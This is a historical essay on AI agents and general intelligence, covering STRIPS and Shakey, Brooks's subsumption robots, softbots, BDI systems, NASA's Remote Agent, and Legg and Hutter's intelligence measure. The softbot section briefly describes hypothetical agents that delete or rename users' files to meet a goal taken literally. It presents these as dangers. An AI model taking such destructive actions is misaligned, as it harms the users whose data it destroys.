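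An action in STRIPS has three parts. The preconditions are the facts that must be true before the robot can take the action. The delete list contains the facts that stop being true, and the add list contains the facts that become true. All other facts carry over to the next state, so an open window stays open without a rule for it.

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, illustrate the method with a robot that has to fetch a box from the next room. At the start, the program's model contains these facts:

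- The robot is in Room 1.
- Box 1 is a box, and it is in Room 2.
- Door 1 connects Rooms 1 and 2, and Door 2 connects Rooms 2 and 3.
- A door that connects one room to another also connects the second to the first.

The goal is for some box to be in Room 1. The robot has two actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door from one room to another | The robot is in the first room; the door connects the two | The robot's old location | The robot is in the second room |
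| Push a box through a door from one room to another | The robot and the box are both in the first room; the door connects the two | The old locations of the robot and the box | The robot and the box are in the second room |

STRIPS works backwards from the goal by means-ends analysis, the method it took from GPS, and uses a theorem prover to find out what is missing:

1. It tries to prove that a box is in Room 1, and fails. The proof would go through if the model contained "Box 1 is in Room 1".
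2. It looks for an action that can add this fact, and finds pushing Box 1 through some door into Room 1.
3. The preconditions of the push become a new goal. Box 1 is in Room 2, and Door 1 connects Room 2 to Room 1, so the only thing missing is "the robot is in Room 2".
4. It looks for an action that can add that, and finds going through a door into Room 2. The preconditions already hold, because the robot is in Room 1 and Door 1 leads to Room 2.
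5. It applies this action to the model, deleting "the robot is in Room 1" and adding "the robot is in Room 2".
6. The preconditions of the push now hold, so it applies the push as well. The model now places the robot and Box 1 in Room 1.
7. It tries the original proof again and succeeds.

The plan is to go through Door 1 into Room 2, then push Box 1 through Door 1 into Room 1. The robot has not moved yet, because the search took place entirely in the model. Minsky had imagined this kind of search in 1955, although here the machine had not learned the descriptions of the actions, which people had written.

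In this example, only one choice made sense at each step. Usually several actions look relevant, and STRIPS has to explore a tree of possibilities. The full experimental world had seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes, and describing it took about 160 axioms. When Fikes and colleagues asked for a plan to push two boxes together and move to the next room, the program took about three minutes to produce one with four actions. A seven-action plan to enter a room and push three boxes together took just over 14 minutes.

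They shortened these times by having the program save its plans in a general form, with blanks in place of particular rooms, doors and boxes wherever the plan would still work. The fetching plan became a plan for entering a neighbouring room and pushing a box from there into any adjoining room, not just the one where the robot started. With earlier plans to draw on, STRIPS solved the three-box problem in under five minutes. It also found an 11-action plan for a problem it could not solve without them, and in a further series its plans reached 19 actions.

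Fikes and colleagues called this learning, and it was, but the program learned from its own reasoning and not from what happened when the robot moved. They acknowledged that if a push regularly failed to have the effect given in its description, the system should correct the description, but they had no method for that. Their results therefore give little support to the argument from experience.

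Assuming that nothing else changes can also make the model wrong. If a lamp is standing on Box 1 when the robot pushes the box into Room 1, the lamp goes too, but the description of the push doesn't include lamps, so the model leaves the lamp in Room 2. To avoid such errors, the programmer has to foresee every side effect. STRIPS also assumed that nothing moved except through the robot's own actions, and that actions happened one at a time and took no time. Fikes and Nilsson later called their answer to the frame problem "vague and flawed", though most research on automatic planning built on it for years.

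Some requests did not fit the method at all, such as Raphael's example of going down a hall and taking a picture through every open doorway. That request is hard to express as a state of the world to bring about, and it needs a plan that repeats itself, which STRIPS could not make.

### How PLANEX carried out the plan

A second program, PLANEX, supervised the robot while it acted. After every action it checked the model, starting from the end of the plan and working backwards. For the box in the next room, the checks are roughly these:

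1. Is Box 1 in Room 1? If so, stop.
2. If not, are the robot and Box 1 together in a room with a door to Room 1? If so, push the box through it.
3. If not, is the robot next door to a room that holds Box 1 and has a door to Room 1? If so, go into that room.
4. If none of these is true, ask STRIPS for a new plan.

If the robot sets off for Room 2 but gets stuck before the door, the third check still succeeds and the robot tries again. If somebody has already carried the box into Room 1 and the model records it, the first check succeeds and the robot stops. If the box is now in Room 3, which has no door to Room 1, every check fails and STRIPS has to make a new plan. Like the homing torpedo, PLANEX used feedback, but it compared the state of the world with what the rest of the plan required and ignored other differences.

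PLANEX could also change the details of a plan. In one experiment Shakey had to cross a second room to reach a third, but a box blocked the door between those two rooms. PLANEX was using the general version of the plan, which did not specify which rooms to pass through, so it sent the robot through a fourth room instead.

Lower-level programs handled smaller mishaps so that PLANEX did not have to. If the robot bumped into an unknown object, the navigation program backed it up, added the object to the map and found a way around it. With each movement, the program also increased its estimate of the error in the robot's recorded position. When that estimate grew too large, the robot photographed a landmark, such as the corner of a room or the edge of a door frame, and corrected its position.

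All this depended on the model being right. PLANEX treated every sensor report as correct and never took a second reading to check. Rodney Brooks later rejected planning from such a model altogether.

Shakey had a goal, a world model, a plan and a way to notice failure, so it was an agent in nearly every sense that people use today. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who co-wrote the 2017 recollections, doubts that it travelled even a kilometre in its whole working life. The results showed that planning and acting are separate problems, because a correct plan was almost useless until a second program monitored its execution. They did not show that such a robot would become more general with more rooms to explore. Funding ended in 1972, when the agency turned from robots to speech understanding and programs built on expert knowledge.

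### Lighthill and the general-purpose robot

In Britain, the applied mathematician James Lighthill attacked the idea of a general-purpose robot. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's research, asked him to assess the field and published his report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, in 1973. Lighthill approved of automation for particular practical tasks and of computer models of the brain. He placed robot building between the two, where researchers justified it as a bridge between them. He thought it had badly disappointed those researchers and had little future.

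Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. The number of possible plans multiplies with every step, so a method that works on a small problem can fail on a slightly larger one. With five choices at each step, as in the GPS example, there are nearly four trillion possible eighteen-step plans. Lighthill argued that programs avoided this problem only when people supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, and that their success therefore did not count as progress towards general intelligence.

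McCarthy replied in a 1974 review that Lighthill's categories left out the field's real subject, how to solve problems and achieve goals in complicated situations. He thought researchers could study this for its own sake, like mathematics, whether or not it helped industry or explained the brain. He said AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, but conceded that too many of them got a computer to do something new and published that without identifying the mechanism that made it possible.

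McCarthy was right about the subject, but recognising the combinatorial explosion did not solve it. The experiments with STRIPS largely support Lighthill. The planner failed on an 11-step problem involving boxes and doors until it had saved solutions to similar problems. But it had found and generalised those solutions itself, so people did not have to supply all the knowledge that kept the search small. British support for AI shrank after Lighthill's report.

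### General intelligence as action

Newell and Simon gave the clearest early statement connecting general intelligence with acting on goals when they accepted the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in October 1975. In their lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they described intelligence as the ability to reach stated ends despite the variations and difficulties of the surroundings. This is easy to miss while computers do limited tasks, because a programmer can foresee everything that might vary. They thought it would become more obvious as people gave computers wider tasks and tried to make them "our agents", able to handle on their own whatever happens in the natural world.

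Newell and Simon then proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. It holds that one kind of machine, a physical symbol system, has everything that "general intelligent action" requires, and that nothing else can produce such action. A machine of this kind stores patterns, combines them into larger expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression stands for an object if the system can use it to affect the object or to adjust its own behaviour to the object. In Shakey's case, "Box 1 is in Room 2" stands for a fact about a real box because it affects where the robot goes. An expression can also stand for a process the system can carry out, such as going through a door. Under the hypothesis, anything with general intelligence will turn out on examination to be a symbol system, and any large enough symbol system can be organised to have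 general intelligence.

Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean action of the same scope as human action. A system capable of it can pursue its ends and adapt to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. This is an early form of the argument from definition. It is also a much harder test than the one Shakey faced, because Shakey's builders had chosen the situations and even the colour of the paint.

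The hypothesis is about symbols, however, and involves agency only through its definition of general intelligence. Newell and Simon did not argue that practice at acting would produce general intelligence, or that work on robots was the best way to reach it. They insisted that their claim was empirical and might be false. An intelligent system that did not work by manipulating symbols would refute half of it, but not their view that general intelligence consists in serving ends in any real situation.

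### Expert systems

The programs that attracted attention and money in the following years were expert systems, which gave advice in one field and were not designed to be general or to act. An expert system contained specialists' knowledge of its field, usually as a large set of if-then rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It asked about the patient's symptoms and laboratory tests, recommended a course of antibiotics, and could explain its reasoning. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, a lecture from the early 1980s, McCarthy reported that MYCIN scored better than medical students and practising physicians, and as well as experts in bacterial disease when they worked under the same conditions.

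McCarthy complained that such programs were brittle. They were hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually failed to detect their own limits. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die first from loss of fluid. MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms and drugs, but no concept of death. It could not predict what would happen if a doctor gave a particular patient penicillin, because its rules led straight from symptoms to treatment.

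McCarthy wanted programs to have common sense, above all knowledge of how situations change, especially as a result of actions. Shakey had a little of this knowledge about boxes and doors, but MYCIN had none about patients. This somewhat supports the view that a broad intelligence needs a model of what actions lead to, even if it only gives advice. It doesn't show that the adviser must also act. McCarthy said MYCIN was useful as it was, provided that the doctor had common sense and understood the program's limits.

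Someone in the audience asked whether a program would have to acquire common sense through years of experience, as people do. McCarthy answered that programs had been learning from experience since the 1950s, but only by adjusting numbers that the programmer had provided. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had improved in this way, but no setting of its numbers could produce certain kinds of play. McCarthy said a program could not learn a new way of behaving until it could represent it.

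## Agent research while general intelligence was out of favour, 1980 to 2008

By 1980 expert systems were drawing much of the attention in AI. Researchers continued to work on agents, but few of the systems they built were meant to be general.

### Describing an agent by what it knows and wants

In August 1980 Allen Newell gave the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Researchers argued constantly about representation, the data structures in which a program stores facts, but used the word "knowledge" loosely. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) defined knowledge as whatever we have to attribute to an agent to predict its actions from its goals.

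Engineers can describe the same computer as circuits, as bits or as a program working on symbols. Newell added a level above the program, where an agent has only a body that can act, goals and knowledge. One law, the principle of rationality, connects them: an agent selects an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and has said she will come, we expect her to arrive, and we need no theory of how her brain works. Similarly, someone who knew Shakey's goal and the contents of its model could predict roughly where it would go without reading the STRIPS code.

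The principle often fails to pick out a single action. Newell added a few rules, such as preferring an action that serves two goals over one that serves either alone, but he thought no set of rules would cover every case. His example was Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", in which a princess's lover has to open one of two doors. One hides a tiger, and the other hides a beautiful woman he must marry if he opens it. The princess knows which is which and signals to him. She wants him to live but doesn't want her rival to have him, so even with a complete list of her knowledge and goals, we could not tell which door she chose. Newell concluded that the knowledge level was "radically incomplete". McCarthy had also left open the choice between conflicting goals in 1958, but Newell acknowledged the gap explicitly.

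The principle also assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. This assumption works well for predicting that a man will find his own bedroom, but badly for predicting what he will conclude from a new set of mathematical axioms in ten minutes.

Newell tied knowledge so closely to action that he found it unclear in what sense a system could have knowledge if nobody could treat it as pursuing goals. This goes further than the argument from definition, because it would make even a very knowledgeable adviser an agent of some kind. But the requirement excludes very little. Even MYCIN, which never acts on a patient, meets it, because we can treat MYCIN as having the goal of recommending the right drug.

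### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks, who led work on mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought the trouble with robots like Shakey began with their model of the world. Shakey had to build its model before it could plan or move, so a mistake in the model affected every later step, and the robot stood still while it computed. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) proposed dividing the robot by activity instead, so that each part connects sensing directly to action.

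Brooks also argued from evolution, which took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish and insects but only a few hundred million more to get to people. He inferred that moving about and surviving in a changing world is the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning comes fairly easily once those abilities are in place. The inference is shaky, because how long evolution took to produce an ability is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. Computers played good chess long before robots could cross a cluttered room, which fits Brooks's view, but computers still could not reason well about everyday life.

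Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture. A simple robot for an office corridor might have three layers, all running at once:

1. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things. If a sensor detects something close, the robot stops or turns away.
2. The next layer makes it wander by choosing a new direction every so often. The lowest layer still steers it around obstacles on the way.
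3. The top layer looks for open space in the distance and heads there, replacing the random directions from the second layer with its own.

If somebody steps out of an office, the lowest layer turns the robot at once, without needing to update a map or make a new plan. If the top layer breaks down, the robot goes back to wandering safely. Engineers build and test each layer on a real robot before adding the next.

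One of these robots, Herbert, took empty drink cans from people's desks. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) describes how one part of its program moved the robot until it faced something shaped like a can. The arm program monitored the wheels and began to search when they stopped turning, without receiving any message that a can had been found. The hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam of infrared light between its fingers. Each action changed the robot's situation in a way that set off the next one. Another robot, the six-legged Genghis, had 12 motors and 21 sensors but no central controller. It walked because each leg responded to its own sensors and to the movements of the others.

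Brooks later clarified that he allowed "partial models of the world" but rejected explicit representations of goals, according to a historical study that shares the title of his paper *Intelligence without Representation*. This approach explains both the success of the robots and their main limitation. They worked unsupervised in ordinary offices, while Shakey could not have worked outside its specially painted rooms. But Herbert's purpose was built into the way its parts fitted together, so engineers would have had to redesign it to make it fetch a stapler instead.

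In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh accepted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to what a creature without concepts can do. If a professor wants to keep the cans on her desk until Friday, a robot that collects cans has to represent something about that desk and that day that its sensors cannot detect. Brooks's robots never overcame this kind of difficulty. They also provide little evidence about the argument from experience, because engineers designed and debugged nearly all of their behaviour by hand. In 2002 iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, began selling the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that was useful in millions of homes but did only one job.

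### Software as a real environment

Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington agreed with Brooks that researchers should build complete agents and test them in real surroundings, but denied that the agents had to be robots. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too. They are cheap to experiment in and let researchers study planning without first solving the mechanics of vision and movement.

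Etzioni's group built a "softbot", or software robot, called Rodney, for the UNIX operating system. Its actions were typed commands, such as one that renames a file, and its senses were commands that return information, such as one that lists the files in a directory. Rodney accepted new goals and worked out for itself which commands would achieve them. A user could tell it to compress every file over ten megabytes at midnight if nobody had changed it for a week, or to display any new message on a bulletin board that contained the word "bicycle". In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal (1994) contrast Rodney with a "Brooksian Creature" that merely follows instincts its programmers gave it.

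The program could not use a planner like STRIPS unchanged, because STRIPS assumed a complete model of the world and no program can know the name of every file on a network. Suppose a user asks for the file called "core-dump". To a planner like STRIPS, the goal is a state in which some file has that name, and the quickest way to achieve this may be to rename the user's unfinished paper. If the user then asks the program to delete core-dump, it will delete the paper. So Etzioni and colleagues marked some goals as facts the program should find out but not change. They also allowed facts to be "unknown" as well as true or false, and let the program gather information by carrying out part of a plan before it had finished planning the rest.

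A later version worked on the internet. In the main example in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994), a user asks the softbot to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University). The softbot runs a command that lists every Mitchell there and asks the user to choose if it finds more than one. Then it has to find Mitchell's address and send the documents. If the user hadn't mentioned the university, the softbot would have estimated the resources needed to search the whole internet for Mitchells and asked for more information instead. It could not yet guess which Mitchell the user meant from, say, a recent email.

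Etzioni and Weld also saw a danger in giving goals to a program that finds its own way to reach them. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90 percent might delete files that nobody could replace. They proposed that a softbot should refuse to make destructive changes and put things back as it found them, but had not yet built these safeguards.

Etzioni was right that an agent can face real problems without a body. On a computer network, it still has to deal with incomplete information, ambiguous requests and a world that changes while it works. But software is more predictable than the physical world, where a robot's wheels can slip, because a command usually does what its manual says. People also had to describe each command to the softbot, just as they had described each of Shakey's actions. They had described more than forty by the time of the 1994 report, and learning new ones by experiment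 was still only a plan. The softbot could take on a wide range of new goals within its small world. Brooks's robots could not take on new goals at all, though they coped with a much messier world.

### Why an agent should stick to its plans

Both kinds of agent had to act before the world changed too much. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), a philosopher and two computer scientists, Bratman, Israel and Pollack, argued that the purpose of plans is to help agents do this. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the action with the best expected result, given everything it believes and wants. The longer the agent takes to work this out, the more likely it is that the facts it started from are no longer true.

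Planning to attend a meeting saves a person thought. She no longer has to work out the best use of her afternoon, only how to get to the meeting. She can ignore options that would make her miss it and arrange other things assuming she will be there. Plans can also be incomplete, so someone who has decided to buy a book can wait until she reaches the till to choose which card to use.

She needs to reconsider her plan sometimes, because never doing so is dangerous, but the plan is no help if she reconsiders it every minute. Bratman and colleagues therefore gave their agent a filter, which discards options that conflict with its existing plans, and an override, which lets certain kinds of conflicting option through for a proper comparison. On the way to the meeting, the woman walks past a shop with a sale on without thinking about it, but a call from her child's school makes her stop and decide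 again. The filter will sometimes discard an option she would have preferred if she had thought about it. Whether the time saved by not considering all the other discarded options makes up for this depends on how quickly her surroundings change and how long she takes to decide.

This became the belief-desire-intention design, or BDI. An agent's beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong. Its desires are the results it would like, which may conflict. Its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a program of this kind called OASIS, which was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. OASIS had one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for the wind and the landing order, with up to 70 or 80 agents at a time. It gave instructions to human flow controllers.

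Suppose the agent for flight QF001 has the goal of landing it at 19:00, and a report of stronger headwinds moves the expected arrival to 19:02. One run of the loop might go like this:

1. The agent reads the report and looks through its library of plans for any that deal with lateness and suit the present conditions. It finds two, flying faster and taking a shorter path.
2. It compares them and chooses to fly faster, because the shorter path would bring the aircraft too close to another one.
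3. It adds this plan to its intentions.
4. It carries out the first action in the plan, which is to send the controller an instruction to increase speed.
5. It collects whatever has happened in the meantime. The radar now shows a higher speed and an expected arrival of 19:00.
6. It drops the intention to speed up, because the aircraft has done so. If no permitted speed could have saved the two minutes, it would have dropped the 19:00 landing as impossible.

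The agent that sets the landing order in OASIS saves work by committing to its choice. Ten aircraft can land in more than 3.6 million different orders, and under decision theory any change in the wind is a reason to work out the best one again. The OASIS agent instead keeps its chosen order until all the aircraft have landed or it no longer believes that the next one can arrive on time. That order may be slightly worse than the best one available, but controllers and pilots get instructions that don't change with every gust.

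Programmers also found such systems easy to change, because they could add a plan for a new situation without rewriting the others. Rao and Georgeff report that changing the pilots' tactics in an air combat simulator took two months when the rules were written in FORTRAN, but less than a day after the team rewrote them as plans.

But people wrote the plans. An OASIS aircraft agent could choose only among the flight paths in its library, and its programmers had included only the most fuel-efficient ones. A later survey, *Planning in BDI agents*, explains that designers often avoided automatic planning to save computing time, and that this limited the agents' independence and flexibility. An agent whose ready-made plans all failed could not invent another. The design was general in the way GPS had been, since the same loop could run an airport or a telephone network once people had supplied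 the knowledge for each.

### "Agent" becomes a common word

In the mid-1990s researchers began to use "agent" as a name for what much of the field was building. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, gave the definition that became standard. An agent in their sense has four properties:

- Autonomy: it works without people intervening directly and has some control over its own actions.
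- Social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and perhaps with people.
- Reactivity: it notices changes in its environment and responds in time.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not only respond to events.

OASIS meets all four criteria, but Brooks's robots have trouble with the second. None of the criteria requires an agent to do more than one job.

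Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, appeared in the same year and taught the whole subject as the design of agents. It started with agents that respond to what they currently sense, then covered agents that keep track of what they cannot see, agents that pursue goals, and agents that weigh one result against another. It presented search, logic, planning and learning as ways for an agent to choose better actions. The book became the standard introduction to AI, and many later researchers learned from it that the field had always been about agents. This approach organised the subject well, but it is weak evidence of what the founders wanted in the 1950s.

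The word "agent" soon covered so much that it explained little. Jennings and Wooldridge conceded that there was "no real agreement" about what an agent was. Under a loose definition of independence, a payroll program that starts itself on the last day of the month would count as an agent. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge tried to exclude such cases in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (1998). They said that a program that shows an icon when new email arrives is not an agent, because it cannot vary what it does to meet its purpose.

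The field had taken up agents without returning to general intelligence, and most of the agents people built were narrow. Etzioni and Weld complained in 1994 that much of the work on software agents went into single-task programs, such as those for scheduling meetings, filtering email or looking up addresses. They were promoting a rival system, but their description was fair, and it also fits OASIS and Herbert.

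### Two complaints from the older generation

Some of the people who had started the field thought it had abandoned its original aim. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nilsson, who had proposed the Shakey project, wrote that AI had set out to build programs with people's general ability to solve problems, but had then turned to programs that performed well in one specialty. He was hopeful because he thought the field was about to return to general programs. He expected these to use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

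In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, an essay from the late 1990s, McCarthy wrote that slow progress and the demand for useful products had led many researchers to "mistakenly redefine AI". They left to people the parts of a task that a program with human-level intelligence would have to do itself, most importantly deciding what matters. In nearly all AI research, a person chose in advance which facts the program would take into account, which McCarthy called a bounded situation. People live in what he called the common-sense situation, where almost any fact may turn out to be relevant.

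He illustrated it with an exam question about finding a building's height with a barometer. The expected answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a string and measure the string, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. No list of facts prepared in advance would let a program mark all of these answers. Similarly, the OASIS agents could deal with wind and runways because their designers knew those would matter, but they had no way to consider anything else.

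McCarthy's complaint was about generality, not the neglect of agents, and an agent that worked only in a bounded situation would not have satisfied him. His advice taker was supposed to accept hints about how to search for an answer, stated as ordinary facts, but he admitted that in almost forty years nobody had managed to start on this. Bar-Hillel had asked in 1958 how a program would pick out the few facts it needed, and McCarthy still had no answer. The two essays are good evidence that the field's aims had narrowed, but McCarthy's also shows why other researchers may have thought it sensible to narrow them.

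### An agent in charge of a spacecraft

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a probe that was testing new technology tens of millions of miles from Earth. Spacecraft normally follow a detailed sequence of timed commands written on the ground, but Remote Agent was given goals instead. One part of it planned the spacecraft's activities, another carried out the plan, and a third compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware and diagnosed the fault when the two disagreed. Shakey's designers had made the same division between planning and execution with STRIPS and PLANEX.

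The experiment began on 17 May. The next day, engineers saw that the ion engine was still running when Remote Agent should have turned it off. Two processes in the part of the program that carried out plans were each waiting for the other, so neither could continue. This could happen only if certain events occurred in a particular order almost simultaneously, and it had never happened in ground tests. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had found errors of the same kind by analysing another part of the program mathematically, but they had not analysed this part. The engineers took back control, found the cause from the data the spacecraft sent, and prepared a shorter test.

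Remote Agent completed that test on 21 May and met all the objectives of the experiment. When its controllers simulated faults, it restarted an electronics unit that had stopped responding, ignored a sensor giving false readings, and switched to another way of steering after a thruster appeared stuck shut. This was the first time an AI program had planned and run a spacecraft's activities without people supervising each step.

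Few agents had had so much independence where mistakes could do so much damage. But Remote Agent's model covered valves, switches and engines, not its own software, where the failure that stopped it occurred. It could recover only from the kinds of trouble its designers had described, which was McCarthy's complaint about bounded situations. People on the ground, who did not have this limit, noticed and diagnosed the problem.

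### The office assistant that led to Siri

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded a much broader agent from 2003 to 2008. CALO, short for "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes", was meant to help an office worker with email, files, meetings and routine tasks, and to improve by learning from that worker. SRI, which had built Shakey, led the project. It involved more than 300 researchers at about 25 universities and companies.

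CALO could sort a user's messages and documents by project, find times for meetings and learn which times the user preferred, and transcribe meetings and list what people had agreed to do. A user could also teach it some procedures, such as filling in a purchase request, by showing it the steps. Its task manager was a belief-desire-intention system descended from the same program as OASIS.

CALO learned from experience in a way that STRIPS and OASIS did not. It covered more kinds of work than most earlier agents because it joined many separate programs, each of which learned one sort of thing. Learning when a user liked to hold meetings did not help it understand a budget. CALO remained a research system, and nobody showed that it could do an assistant's job.

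In 2007 SRI set up a company to sell an assistant that drew on this work. The company released the assistant, Siri, as an iPhone app in February 2010, and Apple bought the company two months later. The first version could book a restaurant table or order a taxi from a spoken request, using services that its designers had connected one by one. If a request fell outside the subjects they had prepared, Siri could do little more than search the web.

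## General intelligence defined as reaching goals, and agents trained by reward, 1997 to 2025

Around 2000, the most ambitious agents could run a spacecraft for a few days or sort an office worker's email, but nobody expected them to match people across most kinds of intellectual task. A few researchers wanted to return to that aim and needed a name for it. Mark Gubrud had used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on new technologies and international security, but few people in AI had read it. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel was compiling a book about machines with broad intelligence and asked colleagues for a title. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel's software company, suggested the same term.

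General-purpose AI had a poor reputation. Several large projects had failed, and mainstream AI had turned to specialised problems. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, was one of the few researchers who wanted to return to general-purpose systems. Wang (2007) writes in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide to the field, that such systems became "less taboo" between about 2004 and 2007, though still far from popular. About 40 researchers came to a workshop in 2006. Wang and Goertzel opened its proceedings by answering common objections, including that AGI was impossible, that it was hype and that it was too early to work on it. The group started its own conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009 because most of the field did not share its view.

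The group did not agree on what "general" meant. Wang and Goertzel wanted a system with the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". Others wanted a system that could solve whatever people can solve. Legg and Marcus Hutter, who was supervising Legg's doctorate in Switzerland, chose the widest range of environments they could define exactly, which was all those a computer could simulate.

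### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they summarized the common features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition as a formula.

Their agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns reward differs between environments. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the player should always guess one. If each coin lands heads 80 percent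 of the time, two heads come up 64 percent of the time, and a player who notices this will switch to guessing two.

The measure adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is never more than 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones.

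Legg and Hutter justified these weights with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 next. Answering 58 involves no arithmetic mistake, but we would not call it the intelligent answer. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, agents that expect simple patterns do better on average.

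Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would get a very low score. It earns almost the maximum reward at chess, but chess is only one fairly complicated environment, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed would score higher, because many environments have some regularity that it can exploit this way.

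AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described in 2000, would get the highest possible score. It considers every environment it might be in, gives each the weight above, revises the weights as it observes more, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it. The formula also can't be used directly as a test, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Joel Veness tried to turn it into a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) by running simple learning programs in many randomly generated environments.

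### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it uses. Legg and Hutter therefore had to choose a reference machine, the imaginary computer on which the programs run. The program for the coin game is shorter on a machine with a built-in command for tossing a coin.

Suppose there are only three environments: the coin game, a maze and a card game. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the coin game and nothing elsewhere. A generalist earns 0.6 in all three. The example uses complexities much smaller than real ones to keep the arithmetic short.

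| | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Weight on machine A | Weight on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 (2 bits) | 0.125 (3 bits) |
| Maze | 0 | 0.6 | 0.125 (3 bits) | 0.125 (3 bits) |
| Card game | 0 | 0.6 | 0.031 (5 bits) | 0.125 (3 bits) |
| **Specialist's score** | | | **0.250** | **0.125** |
| **Generalist's score** | | | **0.244** | **0.225** |

On machine A the specialist is slightly more intelligent. On machine B the generalist is well ahead, although neither agent has changed.

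Changing the reference machine can alter K only by a limited amount. A program of fixed length lets the new machine simulate the old one, so no complexity grows by more than that length. For many purposes this makes the choice of machine harmless, but a difference of ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking of agents could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

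Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They proved that any rule a computer can follow, including "do nothing", scores as close as you like to the maximum on some reference machine. The proof uses a machine on which a very short program describes a dogmatic environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. The short program gives this environment nearly all the weight in the score, so even an agent that does nothing can score near the top. A similar construction can put AIXI near the bottom.

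Leike and Hutter called such machines unnatural but had no accepted way to say which machines are natural. One could require a machine to be easy to imitate on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

Some papers also object to favouring simple environments at all. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Hospitals and companies are not simple environments, so an agent's score would be a poor guide to how it would do in one.

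These objections weaken the formula more than the verbal definition it came from. People can still define intelligence as the ability to reach goals in many environments, but they have to say which environments matter and how much.

### What the argument from definition establishes

Legg and Hutter considered whether something could be intelligent without a goal. They allowed that it might be, in an abstract sense, but said that nobody could observe its intelligence, which would have no practical consequence. If they are right, a general AI has to be an agent.

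Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence makes general AI an agent only in a very wide sense. A reference librarian may start no projects at work and still show a great deal of intelligence when answering questions. Legg and Hutter could reply that the librarian does have a goal, which is to answer correctly. In their framework, an answer counts as an action and a reader's thanks can count as a reward. By the same reasoning, a chatbot is also an agent. Their formula does not measure autonomy. The environment sets the reward, so agents never choose their own goals, and they earn no extra credit for working without supervision.

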